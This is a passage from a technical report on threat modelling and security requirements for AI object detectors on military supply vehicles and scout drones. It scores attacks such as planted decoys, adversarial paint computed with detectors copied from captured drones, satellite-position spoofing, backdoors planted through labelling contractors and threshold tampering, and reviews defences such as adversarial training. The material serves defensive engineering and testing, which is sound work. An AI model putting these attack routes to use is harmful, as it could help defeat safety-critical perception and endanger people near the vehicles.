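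Theft therefore matters, but keeping the weights secret is not enough. Many developers start from the same few public models, and some military products, such as the Ukrainian ZIR module, were trained on public images that an enemy can also download. A project that relies on secrecy should have its testers build a substitute detector from public models and public images of the same vehicles, without access to the real weights. They should then measure how many of the patterns designed to fool the substitute also fool the real detector.

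## Deciding which threats are plausible and which come first

Few projects have the resources to test substitute detectors, check every labelling contractor and lock down every maintenance laptop with equal care. To decide what comes first, a team usually scores each threat on feasibility (how easily an attacker could carry it out) and impact (how much harm would follow).

Feasibility takes the place of probability, which nobody can measure for these attacks. Analysts commonly derive it from five factors:

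- expertise: how much skill the attacker needs
- knowledge: how much the attacker must know about this particular system
- equipment: whether the tools are on general sale or need special construction
- time: how long the preparation takes
- opportunity: how hard it is to get the necessary access, and how long that access lasts

Success rates from experiments cannot replace these scores. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, because a backdoor's success rate and the damage from a printed patch measure different risks. Most of these rates also apply only once the attacker has access, so a backdoor that works 97 per cent of the time is still an unlikely threat if nobody can plant it.

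### Six threats on two missions

The following scores for the supply vehicle and the scout drone are illustrative. Each factor gets 0 points if it is no obstacle to the attacker and up to 3 if it is a serious one. The two vehicles' scores differ only for opportunity, where the first number is for the supply vehicle and the second is for the drone.

| Threat | Route | Expertise | Knowledge | Equipment | Time | Opportunity | Total |
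| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted figures or decoys | Scene | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| Paint and nets that hide an object | Scene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 4 |
| False satellite position | Sensors | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 / 1 | 6 / 5 |
| Backdoor planted at the labelling contractor | Training data | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 / 3 | 10 / 10 |
| Threshold changed through the maintenance laptop | Interior | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 / 3 | 8 / 8 |
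| Paint chosen with a detector copied from a captured vehicle | Capture | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 7 |

A total of 0 to 3 gives a feasibility of 4, the highest level. Totals of 4 to 6 give 3, totals of 7 to 9 give 2, and totals above 9 give 1.

Impact also runs from 1 to 4. A short delay counts as 1 and a failed mission or a damaged vehicle as 2. The loss of a vehicle to the enemy, or a series of failed missions, counts as 3. The highest level is for the death of civilians or friendly troops and for faults that make the whole fleet unreliable. Multiplying feasibility by impact gives the priority:

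| Threat | Supply run | Scout flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted figures or decoys | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Paint and nets | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| False satellite position | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Backdoor | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Changed threshold | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Copied detector | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Planted figures come first on the supply run because they stop the vehicle where an enemy can seize it. The scout drone doesn't stop for anything, so decoys waste only its operator's time and perhaps some shells. The drone's most urgent threat is a false satellite position, which can direct shells at a farm. The same attack does less harm on the supply run because the vehicle's camera and lidar still detect what is on the track.

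These products are useful only for sorting threats. A score of 12 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 6, because the levels are ranks and nobody has measured the distance between them.

### Changing one doubtful score

The backdoor has the least certain score. Its total of 10 is at the edge of a band and includes 3 points for opportunity, which assumes that outsiders have very little access to the contractor's work. If the contractor hires temporary staff without checking them, 2 points may be fairer. The total then falls to 9, which raises feasibility to 2 and doubles the priority to 8. On the supply run, this moves the backdoor from last place to joint second.

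The planted figures stay at the top of the supply run's ranking even if any one difficulty score changes by a point. The scout drone's ranking is less stable, because taking one point off the score for either the painted trucks or the copied detector ties that threat with the false satellite position. A team that finds such a tie should look for better evidence on the doubtful score or treat both threats as urgent.

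### Bates on supply vehicles in a desert war

*Driverless Vehicle Security*, Bates's 2019 master's thesis at Royal Holloway, University of London, scores attacks on fully autonomous military supply vehicles in a desert. It starts from five objectives an enemy would have: capturing a vehicle, sending a captured vehicle back to infect others, causing confusion, surveillance, and disabling or destroying a vehicle. The thesis rates 25 attacks under these objectives, with some appearing under two.

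The method adapts HEAVENS, a scoring model for the security of car electronics. Bates considers the expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity, equipment and cost that an attack requires, and scores each from 0 to 3, with no separate factor for time. A low total means a high threat level. Impact covers safety, finance, politics, operations, and privacy and legislation. HEAVENS weights a safety impact ten times as heavily as an operational one. Bates reduces this to three times, because a desert war zone contains fewer people and many of them are probably enemy fighters. That reduction would be hard to justify on a track or road that civilians use.

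Three attacks came out as high risks:

- A person walks in front of the vehicle, which stops and can be captured.
- The enemy switches on microphones in the entertainment system and listens to the troops on board.
- The enemy extracts the history of the vehicle's movements.

All three threats are simple. The first requires only knowing that the vehicle stops for people, and Bates found no easy remedy for it. A vehicle that keeps driving could kill a child or a surrendering soldier, and an enemy could imitate any sign of surrender that the software accepts. The microphones matter less for an unmanned supply vehicle, but its movement history would still reveal the depot's location to an enemy.

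An attack that spoofs or jams the visual sensors to make the vehicle see an obstacle received only a medium rating. Bates expected this attack to be harder in an open desert than in woodland, so it would need a new score for the example vehicle's forest track. None of the 25 attacks in the thesis involves training data or patterns computed to fool a detector, so the thesis can't be used to compare those with the rest.

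The scores are as sensitive to small changes as the invented ones above. Walking in front of the vehicle has a difficulty total of 2, and one more point would have reduced the overall rating to medium. The thesis also seems to contain an arithmetic error. For a false satellite position that makes the vehicle hit an obstacle, it gives an impact total of 33, the top of the medium band, but the individual scores (3 + 1 + 10 + 10 + 10) add up to 34, the bottom of the high band. With the correct sum, this attack would probably have been a fourth high risk.

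A more basic problem is that Bates assumes an enemy with high technical skill and up to government-level funding, but still counts expertise and cost as obstacles. The attack that sends a captured vehicle home with malicious software has by far the largest impact total, 610, but only a low threat level because its difficulty points total 8. One of those points is for a cost that any organisation could easily meet, and without it the threat level would be medium.

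### The 2026 assessment of neural networks in cars

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines two methods from automotive standards to examine camera perception in self-driving cars. The safety method rates a hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and whether the driver can still prevent harm. The security method rates a threat by its impact and feasibility.

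Each method misses something that the other covers. A situation that rarely arises by chance gets a low safety rating, but an attacker can create it on purpose. For example, the researchers consider outputs that defy common sense, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, to be a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem.

Five of the nine threats were rated high risk. Two of these exploit objects or conditions missing from the training data. The other three are a crafted object in the scene, a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road, and manipulated images in the training data. Only delays in passing on the output were rated low risk.

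Manipulated training images were also the only threat rated highly feasible, and the reason given in the ratings table is "easy injection". The worked example gave its backdoor the lowest feasibility. Raising that to 3 would tie the backdoor for first place on both missions, with 12 points. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the levels by their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. Their high rating for manipulated training images fits a project that collects images from the open internet better than one with a closed military archive, so a team has to establish which of the two its project resembles before it uses the score.

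### What practitioners say attackers can reach

Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what third parties could access. Of these, 71.6 per cent replied that their training data was closed to outsiders, and only 6.6 per cent said it was public. That makes "easy injection" look too pessimistic, though at least 42 per cent of the projects with closed data had taken some of it from public sources. In the whole sample, 48.1 per cent fine-tuned models from elsewhere, which gives attackers another way in.

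Researchers tend to study attackers with far more access than practitioners typically report. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker altered 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. The share was also 10 to 30 per cent in 20 of 32 backdoor papers, but at most about a tenth of practitioners took that share of their data from public sources. Eight of eleven black-box methods needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but just 4.8 per cent of practitioners set a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries, allowed very few or set no limit.

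The plausibility of an evasion attack depends mainly on whether the attacker needs the model. A white-box attack requires both the model and a way to submit inputs, and only 4.1 per cent of practitioners gave third parties both. An attack that doesn't need the model requires only a way to submit inputs, which 34.6 per cent gave them.

About 9 per cent of the participants worked in the car industry or for its suppliers. Grosse and colleagues note that the real level of threat may be higher than these answers suggest.

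### The case that real attackers choose something simpler

Most computed attacks rely on gradients, which tell the attacker how each small change to an input would alter the model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers outside the laboratory seldom compute them. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that came from a gradient-based attack. Their explanation is that an attacker with several ways to reach a goal picks the one that takes the fewest resources.

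Research papers rarely report how much money or effort an attack takes. Of 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Researchers usually count queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get past a detector of fraudulent web pages, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their experience with such pages. An enemy in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's approach, so it makes sense to score time separately.

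Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, argue that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. An intruder can slow the system down, flood it with false positives or make the model less accurate without computing any pattern. This is true only "assuming cyber access", so a feasibility score has to include how hard that access is to get. Someone who already controls the scout drones' maintenance laptop only needs to change one threshold, while a truck crew without access to it can still try to fool the drones with paint.

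Newer papers repeat the sceptical view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese's team as finding no concrete evidence that a real intruder has used gradients. It adds that outsiders can neither see nor query the model, and that network data can be changed only in limited ways. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because owners guard their parameters closely. It considers transfer attacks the most realistic kind.

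### What changes when the attacker is a state

These arguments are strong for web pages and company networks. They rest on conditions that a war removes one after another.

A state can keep a laboratory working on one type of drone for months, and it pays for the expertise once. Bates similarly argues that a large investment in an attack device may be worthwhile for an enemy if soldiers can then use it repeatedly without an expert.

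A military adversary also has captured hardware. A force that loses drones cannot control who gets the models on them, which weakens both the claim that owners guard their parameters and the survey's figure of 4.1 per cent.

Finally, a state's troops control much of the scene. A truck crew can change almost anything about their truck's appearance as long as it still drives, whereas someone trying to get past a network's defences has to keep the data valid.

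Rescoring the copied detector once the laboratory has a working pattern raises its priority from 8 to 16, ahead of everything else. The next crew needs no expertise or further knowledge, and the drone is already in enemy hands, so only equipment and painting time still add to the total, at 1 point each. The total for the scout drone therefore falls from 7 to 2, and feasibility rises to 4. This assumes the pattern is coarse enough for the drone's camera to resolve at a kilometre, and many published patterns are too fine for that.

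The sceptics are probably right that vehicles will most often meet cheap methods such as decoys, nets and jamming. Even states prefer these, and there is no public evidence of camouflage designed with a captured detector. An enemy has more reason to use computed patterns when the cheap methods stop working, for instance after a detector is retrained to recognise ordinary nets.

### Why frequencies are missing

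A count of real attacks would settle much of this dispute, but an attack that uses paint to hide a truck leaves no report. Even if someone later finds the truck in the recorded video, they may mistake the miss for one of the many that occur without an attack.

Even with a recorded input, defenders can tell little about who caused it. *SHERLOC* (2026), which tries to infer an attacker's characteristics from the attacks themselves, starts from the observation that defenders almost never know an attacker's beliefs, objective or capabilities. They reliably know only what entered the model. Grosse's team asked practitioners how easy attacks would be to detect, but the answers spread so evenly around the middle of the scale that the researchers could not use them.

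In war, a force that has found a way past enemy drones also has reason to keep it secret, as does the drones' owner.

A clean record is therefore weak evidence that no attacks occurred. Suppose an enemy attacks a unit's perception on 10 of 1,000 flights, and analysts recognise one such attack in ten. The chance that they recognise none is 0.9^10, so about 35 per cent of such units would report no attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues are similarly careful about their own search. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

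### Planning for an attacker who knows the detector

Without data on how often each kind of attack occurs, a designer could plan for the attacker who seems most common today or for one who knows the detector's parameters. The second choice is defensible mainly because an enemy who has copied a detector keeps that knowledge, and it stays useful until the owner changes the model. According to Bates, military vehicles stay in service for around 20 years, so an assumption about what the enemy knows this year covers a small part of that time.

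Assuming a well-informed attacker is also more practical, because testers can give themselves the model's parameters and measure what such an attacker would achieve, while nobody can say what an average attacker knows. If the strongest adversarial patterns they can compute fail at mission distances, the team has some reason to spend its money elsewhere. This is not proof, because a better method may appear later.

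Planning only for expert attackers would also be a mistake, because it leaves out decoys. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. On the forest track, a cheap measure against decoy figures may prevent more halts than an expensive one against white-box patterns.

A team can account for both attackers by scoring each threat twice, once for an enemy without a copy of the detector and once for an enemy with one. In the example, the copied detector scores 8 for the scout drone before the laboratory has succeeded and 16 afterwards. The team should start preparing for the second score when the first drone goes missing over enemy territory. Bates and Akram (2020), in *Driverless Vehicle Security for Military Applications*, likewise warn against treating a risk assessment as static, since equipment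 gets cheaper and technology spreads. The team should therefore record the date of each score, the reason for it and any event that would require revising it, such as a lost vehicle, a new labelling contractor or a striped truck that nobody has seen before.

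## Setting confidentiality, integrity and availability requirements

Teams use priority scores to decide which threat to work on first, but a supplier needs requirements that specify what the vehicle must do under a given threat and how a tester can check it. A requirement should be stricter where a failure would do more harm, so teams usually rate the harm first.

### One impact level for each property

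US federal agencies use FIPS 199, a standard from 2004, to rate the harm a security breach could cause. A system's owner lists the types of information in it and considers what would happen if an outsider read each one, if someone altered it, or if it were missing when people needed it. The owner uses the answers to set impact levels for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The level is "low" for limited harm to operations, property or people, "moderate" for serious harm, and "high" for severe or catastrophic harm. It does not depend on how easily an attacker could cause the harm.

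For the system as a whole, each property takes the highest level that any type of information has for it. The two example vehicles might get these levels, in the order confidentiality / integrity / availability:

| Information | Supply vehicle | Scout drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector weights and thresholds | moderate / high / moderate | high / high / moderate |
| Objects sent to the planner or operator | low / high / high | moderate / high / moderate |
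| Video, routes and logs | moderate / low / low | high / moderate / low |
| Whole vehicle | moderate / high / high | high / high / moderate |

The supply vehicle's object list has a high availability requirement because a delay can get someone on the track killed. A late report from the scout drone usually means only a missed opportunity, as long as it includes the time of the sighting. The drone's model weights need more confidentiality than the supply vehicle's because a copy would help an enemy hide trucks from the other twenty-nine drones.

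Civilian agencies then give the system a single overall level, the highest of its three. Both vehicles would therefore be rated "high". The supply vehicle's detector would need the strictest secrecy, even though its most useful secret is that the vehicle stops for people, which anyone beside the track can observe. CNSSI 1253, the corresponding instruction for US national security systems, keeps the three levels separate. This allows 27 combinations instead of three, so a project can require high availability without also requiring secrecy it does not need.

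### The US Defense Department's guide

The US Department of Defense (DoD) applies CNSSI 1253 to all its systems, including those that are not national security systems. Version 2 of its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) explains how to do this for AI. The owner first identifies the mission and how the developers will build the system, then lists the types of information and traces each one through its life cycle. The owner should review the confidentiality, integrity and availability levels at least whenever the system needs a new authorisation, because its outputs may call for a different level. For example, a month of the scout drone's detections reveals more than a single frame of a road, because it shows which roads the force watches.

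The next step is to link threats to controls, which are standard security measures with codes such as SI-7 for integrity checks on software. The guide takes its threats from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. ATLAS draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by security researchers, and sorts techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage. An attack with a copied detector would look like this in its terms:

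| What happens | ATLAS technique |
| --- | --- |
| The enemy copies the weights from a captured drone | Full ML Model Access |
| A laboratory computes a paint scheme | Craft Adversarial Data |
| It tests the scheme on the copy | Verify Attack |
| A crew paints its trucks and drives past other drones | Physical Environment Access |
| The drones miss the trucks | Evade ML Model |

Four of these five techniques are among the 23 threats that the guide lists for systems in use. One general paragraph covers mitigations for all 23, listing configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. The long table of controls that follows has separate columns for the model and for the computers and software that host it, but does not match controls to threats. Cryptography could stop the first step of the attack above, but none of the mitigations in the general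 paragraph would help the drone detect a painted truck.

DoD calls these tables a starting point and says AI needs testing in realistic, contested conditions. But the guide leaves performance expectations to other documents, so a team that follows it closely may still have no figure for how many painted trucks the drone must find.

DoD organisations also set their own tolerance for risk, and owners select the controls that are appropriate and feasible. Owners must document each deviation and track any remaining risk, and an authorising official decides whether the system may operate. Autonomous vehicles come under the guide's rules for weapon systems, which require a full authorisation for the vehicle and a separate, lighter assessment for the model. The freedom to set risk tolerance and select controls makes sense because the supply vehicle and the scout drone differ so much. But it also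 means that a poor threat model leads to a poor choice of controls, and following the guide will not expose the mistake.

### SAFE-AI and newer drafts

*SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), links threats and controls more closely. It divides a system into the environment (network, computing and storage), the software platform, the AI model and the data, and lists controls for each threat under the parts they apply to. It also identifies 100 controls in NIST's general catalogue that AI may affect, and provides questions for assessors to ask system owners.

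The most useful column in their table for a threat model describes residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls are in place. If the threat is destruction or corruption of a model, the residual risks are insiders and unnoticed changes. If the threat is exposure of the model, one residual risk is that routine use may reveal how it works, for instance when the supply vehicle halts in front of a witness.

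SAFE-AI also covers patches that an attacker places in the physical scene, which it classes as "physical breaches". Its recommendations include detecting physical tampering and using anti-tamper technology. These measures help if someone opens the drone but, like STRIDE, they do not address the painted truck. SAFE-AI does not help set impact levels either, because it adds to three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process and leaves the categorisation step unchanged.

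SAFE-AI was created partly because NIST had not yet adapted its control catalogue to AI. NIST has now begun that work. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft published in December, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) announce a series of "overlays" that will help organisations to choose and adapt the most important controls for AI systems. The draft is for organisations of every kind, whereas the 2023 NATO report that Mancini's threat assessment draws on deals specifically with unmanned and autonomous vehicles.

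### How much secrecy a mission can afford

According to the DoD, confidentiality and integrity are often the primary objectives for AI systems, but availability is also necessary because these systems can give soldiers timely information. However, Kaasen and colleagues at FFI, who attacked a THeMIS vehicle from within, hold that effects on safety matter as much as lost secrets. Mancini, also at FFI, argues that too much effort to prevent leaks can keep soldiers from information they need, making the force less effective.

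Mancini traces the problem to the way armed forces have valued information. They used to count only classified information as an asset and value it by its classification level. An attacker who alters the supply vehicle's list of obstacles can kill someone, but under that approach the list has no value because it is unclassified and out of date within a second. Mancini therefore wants designers to consider the integrity and availability of steering systems whatever their classification. Norwegian law has made a similar change and now treats any system that supports a fundamental national function as an asset.

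The two positions are closer than they sound, because DoD's guide lets the mission determine the levels and CNSSI 1253 permits a high level for availability alone. The difference matters most when a hurried team relies on defaults. If the team assumes that confidentiality and integrity come first, it may give the supply vehicle a low availability level without considering the person on the track. Mancini's view seems the better default for vehicles that can run people over, though it is based on experience from defence projects, not measurements.

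Mancini also objects, more fundamentally, that complying with a list of controls does not guarantee adequate protection for the assets that matter most. Mancini proposes instead to measure what the force gets from a system, using parameters such as time, precision, cost and capacity, and to set a limit on the loss that commanders will accept. In the minehunting example, precision (the number of correctly classified mines) carries the most weight, followed by the savings on trained operators and then the time to clear an area. For the scout drone, precision could be the share of passing trucks that it reports. Commanders can then decide whether reporting four trucks in five is enough.

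### Weapons that face adaptive opponents

The US DoD's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires testing to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons function as intended in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. In 2012, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the directive's first version already listed enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

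The directive would cover the armed vehicle that watches a road, even though an operator approves each shot. It would not cover the supply vehicle or the scout drone, which are unarmed. "Adaptive" is the difficult part of the requirement, because a defence that stops last year's camouflage may fail against an opponent who has studied the defence. One defence in the FlyTrap tests failed once the researchers adapted their pattern to it.

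A project should confirm which version is in force before it signs a contract, because a new one was due by 3 September 2026. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending.

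The directive's scope could also change. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If a later version uses that definition, it could cover the perception software of an unarmed scout drone.

### Requirements for the two vehicles

The table below lists requirements derived from the main threats to the example vehicles. The figures are illustrative. In a real project the commander should decide how much loss is acceptable, because a supplier benefits from targets that are easy to meet.

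| Threat | Vehicle and property | Requirement | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted figures | Supply vehicle, availability | With ten figures on the 6 km track, the trip takes at most 46 minutes | 20 trips, with the figures in new places each time |
| Person hidden from the lidar | Supply vehicle, integrity | At 10 km/h in daylight, the vehicle stops at least 2 metres short of a person who is missing from the lidar data | 300 approaches to a dummy, no failures |
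| Frozen or delayed sensor data | Supply vehicle, availability | The vehicle starts to brake within 0.5 seconds after either sensor stops delivering new frames | 100 interruptions of each sensor, no failures |
| Paint and nets, including paint chosen with a copied detector | Scout drone, integrity | The drone reports a disguised truck on at least 80 per cent of passes | 100 passes |
| False satellite position | Scout drone, integrity | No reported position is wrong by more than 100 metres unless the drone marks it as doubtful | 300 simulated flights with slowly shifting signals, no failures |
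| Changed threshold or reloaded old release | Scout drone, integrity | The drone refuses to take off if its weights, thresholds or programs differ from the current release | Testers alter each file in turn and load every earlier release |
| Crowded scene | Scout drone, availability | With 200 vehicles in view, a report is ready within 2 seconds | One hour on the drone's own computer at its highest permitted temperature |
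| Captured drone | Scout drone, confidentiality | A skilled team cannot read the weights, thresholds or recordings within 30 days | An outside team receives three drones |
| False labels from a contractor | Both, integrity | The developers find the source of 200 false labels among 100,000 images before training starts | Independent staff plant false labels in ten deliveries |

The 46 minutes allow the operator one minute to clear each figure, half the time allowed in the earlier example. The 30 days cover the 21 days the unit needs to notice a problem and replace the detector, plus a margin. After that, a copy of the old weights is less useful to the enemy, although the recordings may still show where the drones fly.

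The crowded scene needs to be tested on the drone's own computer because drones have little computing power, memory or electricity to spare. Veprytska and Kharchenko (2024) point out in *Analysis of AI powered attacks and protection of UAV assets* that extreme temperatures can make the equipment malfunction, and that hardware built for such conditions is usually slower. A processing time measured on an office workstation therefore doesn't show that the drone will process the scene fast enough in hot weather.

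### Rewriting "robust to adversarial attack"

A contract might simply require that the detector be "robust to adversarial attack". The supplier could claim to have met this by showing one sticker that failed. The customer could reject any detector at all, because some attack will probably always work. A testable version for the scout drone would be longer:

A test team with a copy of the detector and 20 working days designs paint schemes for a standard army truck. The drone must report the truck in each scheme on at least 80 per cent of complete passes, with 95 per cent confidence, in daylight and at distances of 400 to 1,000 metres. It must use the same threshold as on missions and make no more than two false truck reports per flight hour.

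Each part closes a loophole:

| Part | What it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| Attack: a copy of the detector and 20 days | Tests against weak patterns only |
| Range: 400 to 1,000 metres in daylight | Good results from 60 metres above a car park |
| Measure: complete passes at the mission threshold | An average score that hides missing trucks |
| Confidence: 95 per cent | A lucky result from five passes |
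| Limit on false reports | A threshold so low that the drone reports everything |

The confidence level determines how many passes the drone must get right in the test. To show a rate of 80 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, it must report the truck on at least 87 of 100 passes, because a drone with a true rate of exactly 80 per cent would do that well by luck about 5 per cent of the time. Even a drone with a true rate of 90 per cent would fail the test about one time in eight. More passes would reduce this risk to the supplier, and the contract should specify who pays for them.

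The requirement says "against each scheme" because an average can conceal a failure against one of them. Suppose the team designs ten schemes, and the drone reports the truck on 95 per cent of passes with nine of them but on only 20 per cent with the tenth. The average of 87.5 per cent appears to meet the requirement, but the enemy will use the tenth scheme. If flying 100 passes against every scheme is too expensive, the team can try all ten briefly and spend the 100 passes on the one that hides the truck best. It should not count the results of the brief trials, because that scheme may have done best in them partly by chance.

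### No failures in 300 trials

Several requirements in the table demand 300 trials without a failure. The number comes from the rule of three, a quick way to calculate what a clean test record proves. If a vehicle fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

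(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 trials, the bound is about 1 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher than that, 300 trials without a failure would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 3% |
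| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent. The team would need roughly 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1 per cent. It should not just repeat the 300 trials until it gets a failure-free series, because even an unreliable vehicle will eventually produce one.

Even with a failure rate of 1 per cent, a supply vehicle that meets the attack 50 times in a year has about a 40 per cent chance of failing at least once. Each approach to the dummy might take ten minutes, so 300 approaches would take 50 hours, and establishing a bound of 0.1 per cent would take 500 hours. Simulation can supply large numbers of trials more easily, but then the bound applies to the simulated vehicle, and the team has to show separately that the simulation matches the real vehicle.

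Testers can easily overcount independent trials. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 frames, but if they all show the same truck from the same side, they amount to little more than one trial. The rule of three doesn't work for so few trials, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95 per cent on the failure rate after a single success. Trials are closer to independent when testers change the person's clothes, position, background and lighting between approaches.

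The bound also holds only for the attack that the team tested. After 300 approaches without a failure against one method of hiding a person from the lidar, the team still knows nothing about other methods, and a clever opponent will look for them. For the same reason, the result may not hold for a retrained detector.

### When the properties conflict

A requirement for one property can make another harder to meet. For example, erasing the detector when the vehicle seems to be in enemy hands protects confidentiality, but a false alarm leaves the vehicle unable to detect objects.

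For the unit with thirty scout drones, if erasure works in nine out of ten cases where a drone would otherwise have been readable, the enemy's chance of obtaining at least one readable drone falls from 34 to about 4 per cent in a week, and from 81 to about 15 per cent in four weeks. But if the trigger also goes off by mistake on 0.5 per cent of the unit's 210 weekly flights, the unit has about one false alarm a week. If the software erases everything, including what the drone needs to fly, the unit loses a drone with each false alarm. If it erases only the detector and the recordings, the drone can still fly home, and the unit loses one mission. But a captured drone then still contains its route home, which leads to the launch site.

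For the scout drone, with high confidentiality and moderate availability, erasure is probably worth losing one mission a week. The supply vehicle's levels favour keeping the detector. If the vehicle erases its detector by mistake halfway along the track, it halts there until somebody fetches it, and the enemy may arrive first. An enemy who knows what triggers erasure could also cause it deliberately, perhaps by rocking the vehicle. A better requirement would allow erasure only on the operator's command, or when someone opens the housing while the radio link is down.

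Mancini gives another example of such a conflict. Authenticating sensor data protects a self-driving vehicle against forged data, but the extra processing can delay its controls and create a safety hazard. The severity depends on speed. During a 20-millisecond delay, the supply vehicle travels 6 centimetres at 10 km/h, which it can easily tolerate, while a drone at 100 km/h travels 56 centimetres. The requirement should set one time limit for the whole chain from sensor to brake, including security checks. Otherwise the total delay may be unsafe even if the perception and security teams each meet their own limit.

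Two controls on DoD's list conflict, since one is to keep previous configurations and the other is to remove previous versions of software. Keeping old configurations lets a unit return to a trusted detector if the new one has a backdoor. Removing old software prevents an attacker from reloading a detector that a known paint scheme fools. Both are possible if the developers store the old releases and the drones accept one only after an authorised person has signed it again.

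Keeping weaknesses secret can also harm the force itself. Suppose tests show that a certain net hides trucks from the scout drone on one approach in five. If only the developers may see this result, operators have no reason to fly a second pass from another direction. But sending the report to every unit would let the enemy learn which net to buy from a single captured tablet. The force could order two passes from different directions without explaining why, although an enemy who sees the drones return may work out the reason.

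## How the requirements shape the design and its testing

Once a project has set its requirements, the designers look for measures that meet them. Every measure has drawbacks, such as needing more training images, using computing time or causing false alarms, and a few give the enemy a new way to stop the vehicle. Each measure must also work against an opponent who knows about it.

### Training a detector to ignore patches

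The scout drone must report a disguised truck on at least 80 per cent of passes. The usual way to harden a detector against computed patterns is adversarial training, in which software repeatedly computes new patterns to fool the detector and trains the detector on them. This can be unstable and takes a lot of data, but a unit may have only a few hundred labelled images of its operating area.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tried to do without computed patterns. They took a detector that could already find cars from above and trained it further in three phases:

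1. ordinary fine-tuning on images from the new site, with artificial snow, rain, fog and changes of light
2. fine-tuning on images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and every car carries a patch of random pixels
3. fine-tuning on a mixture of the blackened images and complete ones

The black background makes the detector rely on the car rather than its surroundings. The random patches train it to recognise cars with something on the roof. Without the third phase, the detector produced many false detections in complete images, and average precision on cars without patches was 0.64. The third phase raised it to 1.00. These steps need no extra labels because the boxes already exist.

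The main experiment used 780 training images and 63 test images, all from a fixed camera above a side street. The table compares the average confidence for cars under ordinary fine-tuning and under ARMOR. A detector usually reports objects with confidence above 0.50.

| Test | Fine-tuning only | ARMOR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch, attacker does not know the defence | 0.36 | 0.73 |
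| Digital patch, attacker knows the defended model | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch on a real car's roof | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving model cars, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving model cars, printed patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Drone above a car park, attacker knows the defended model | 0.43 | 0.71 |

ARMOR enables the detector to report the car with the printed patch, which it otherwise misses. But the tests with printed patches covered only an attacker who did not know the defence. The team also varied its digital attack on the defended model in five ways, and the strongest version lowered confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. So an enemy with a copy of the defended detector could probably still hide some vehicles.

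The most awkward result for a scout drone is the one for moving cars without a patch. The team tested three palm-sized cars with pull-back motors, because driving real cars fast in a small street would have been dangerous. Motion blur hardly affected the fine-tuned detector, but ARMOR's confidence fell to 0.65, and the scores varied so much that many cars probably scored below 0.50. Wang and colleagues suspect that their training makes the detector depend on the car's own features, which look different when blurred. A supplier could therefore meet the requirement for disguised trucks with a detector that misses more of the ordinary ones. The contract also needs a minimum for plain, moving trucks, and the training images should include such trucks.

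These are average scores per car, so they do not show how many complete passes would end with a report. The street scene also comes from the 2022 work by Du and colleagues that Woo and Lee cite for their physical tests, so the two studies may not be fully independent.

### Fusion when one sensor is under attack, and when two are

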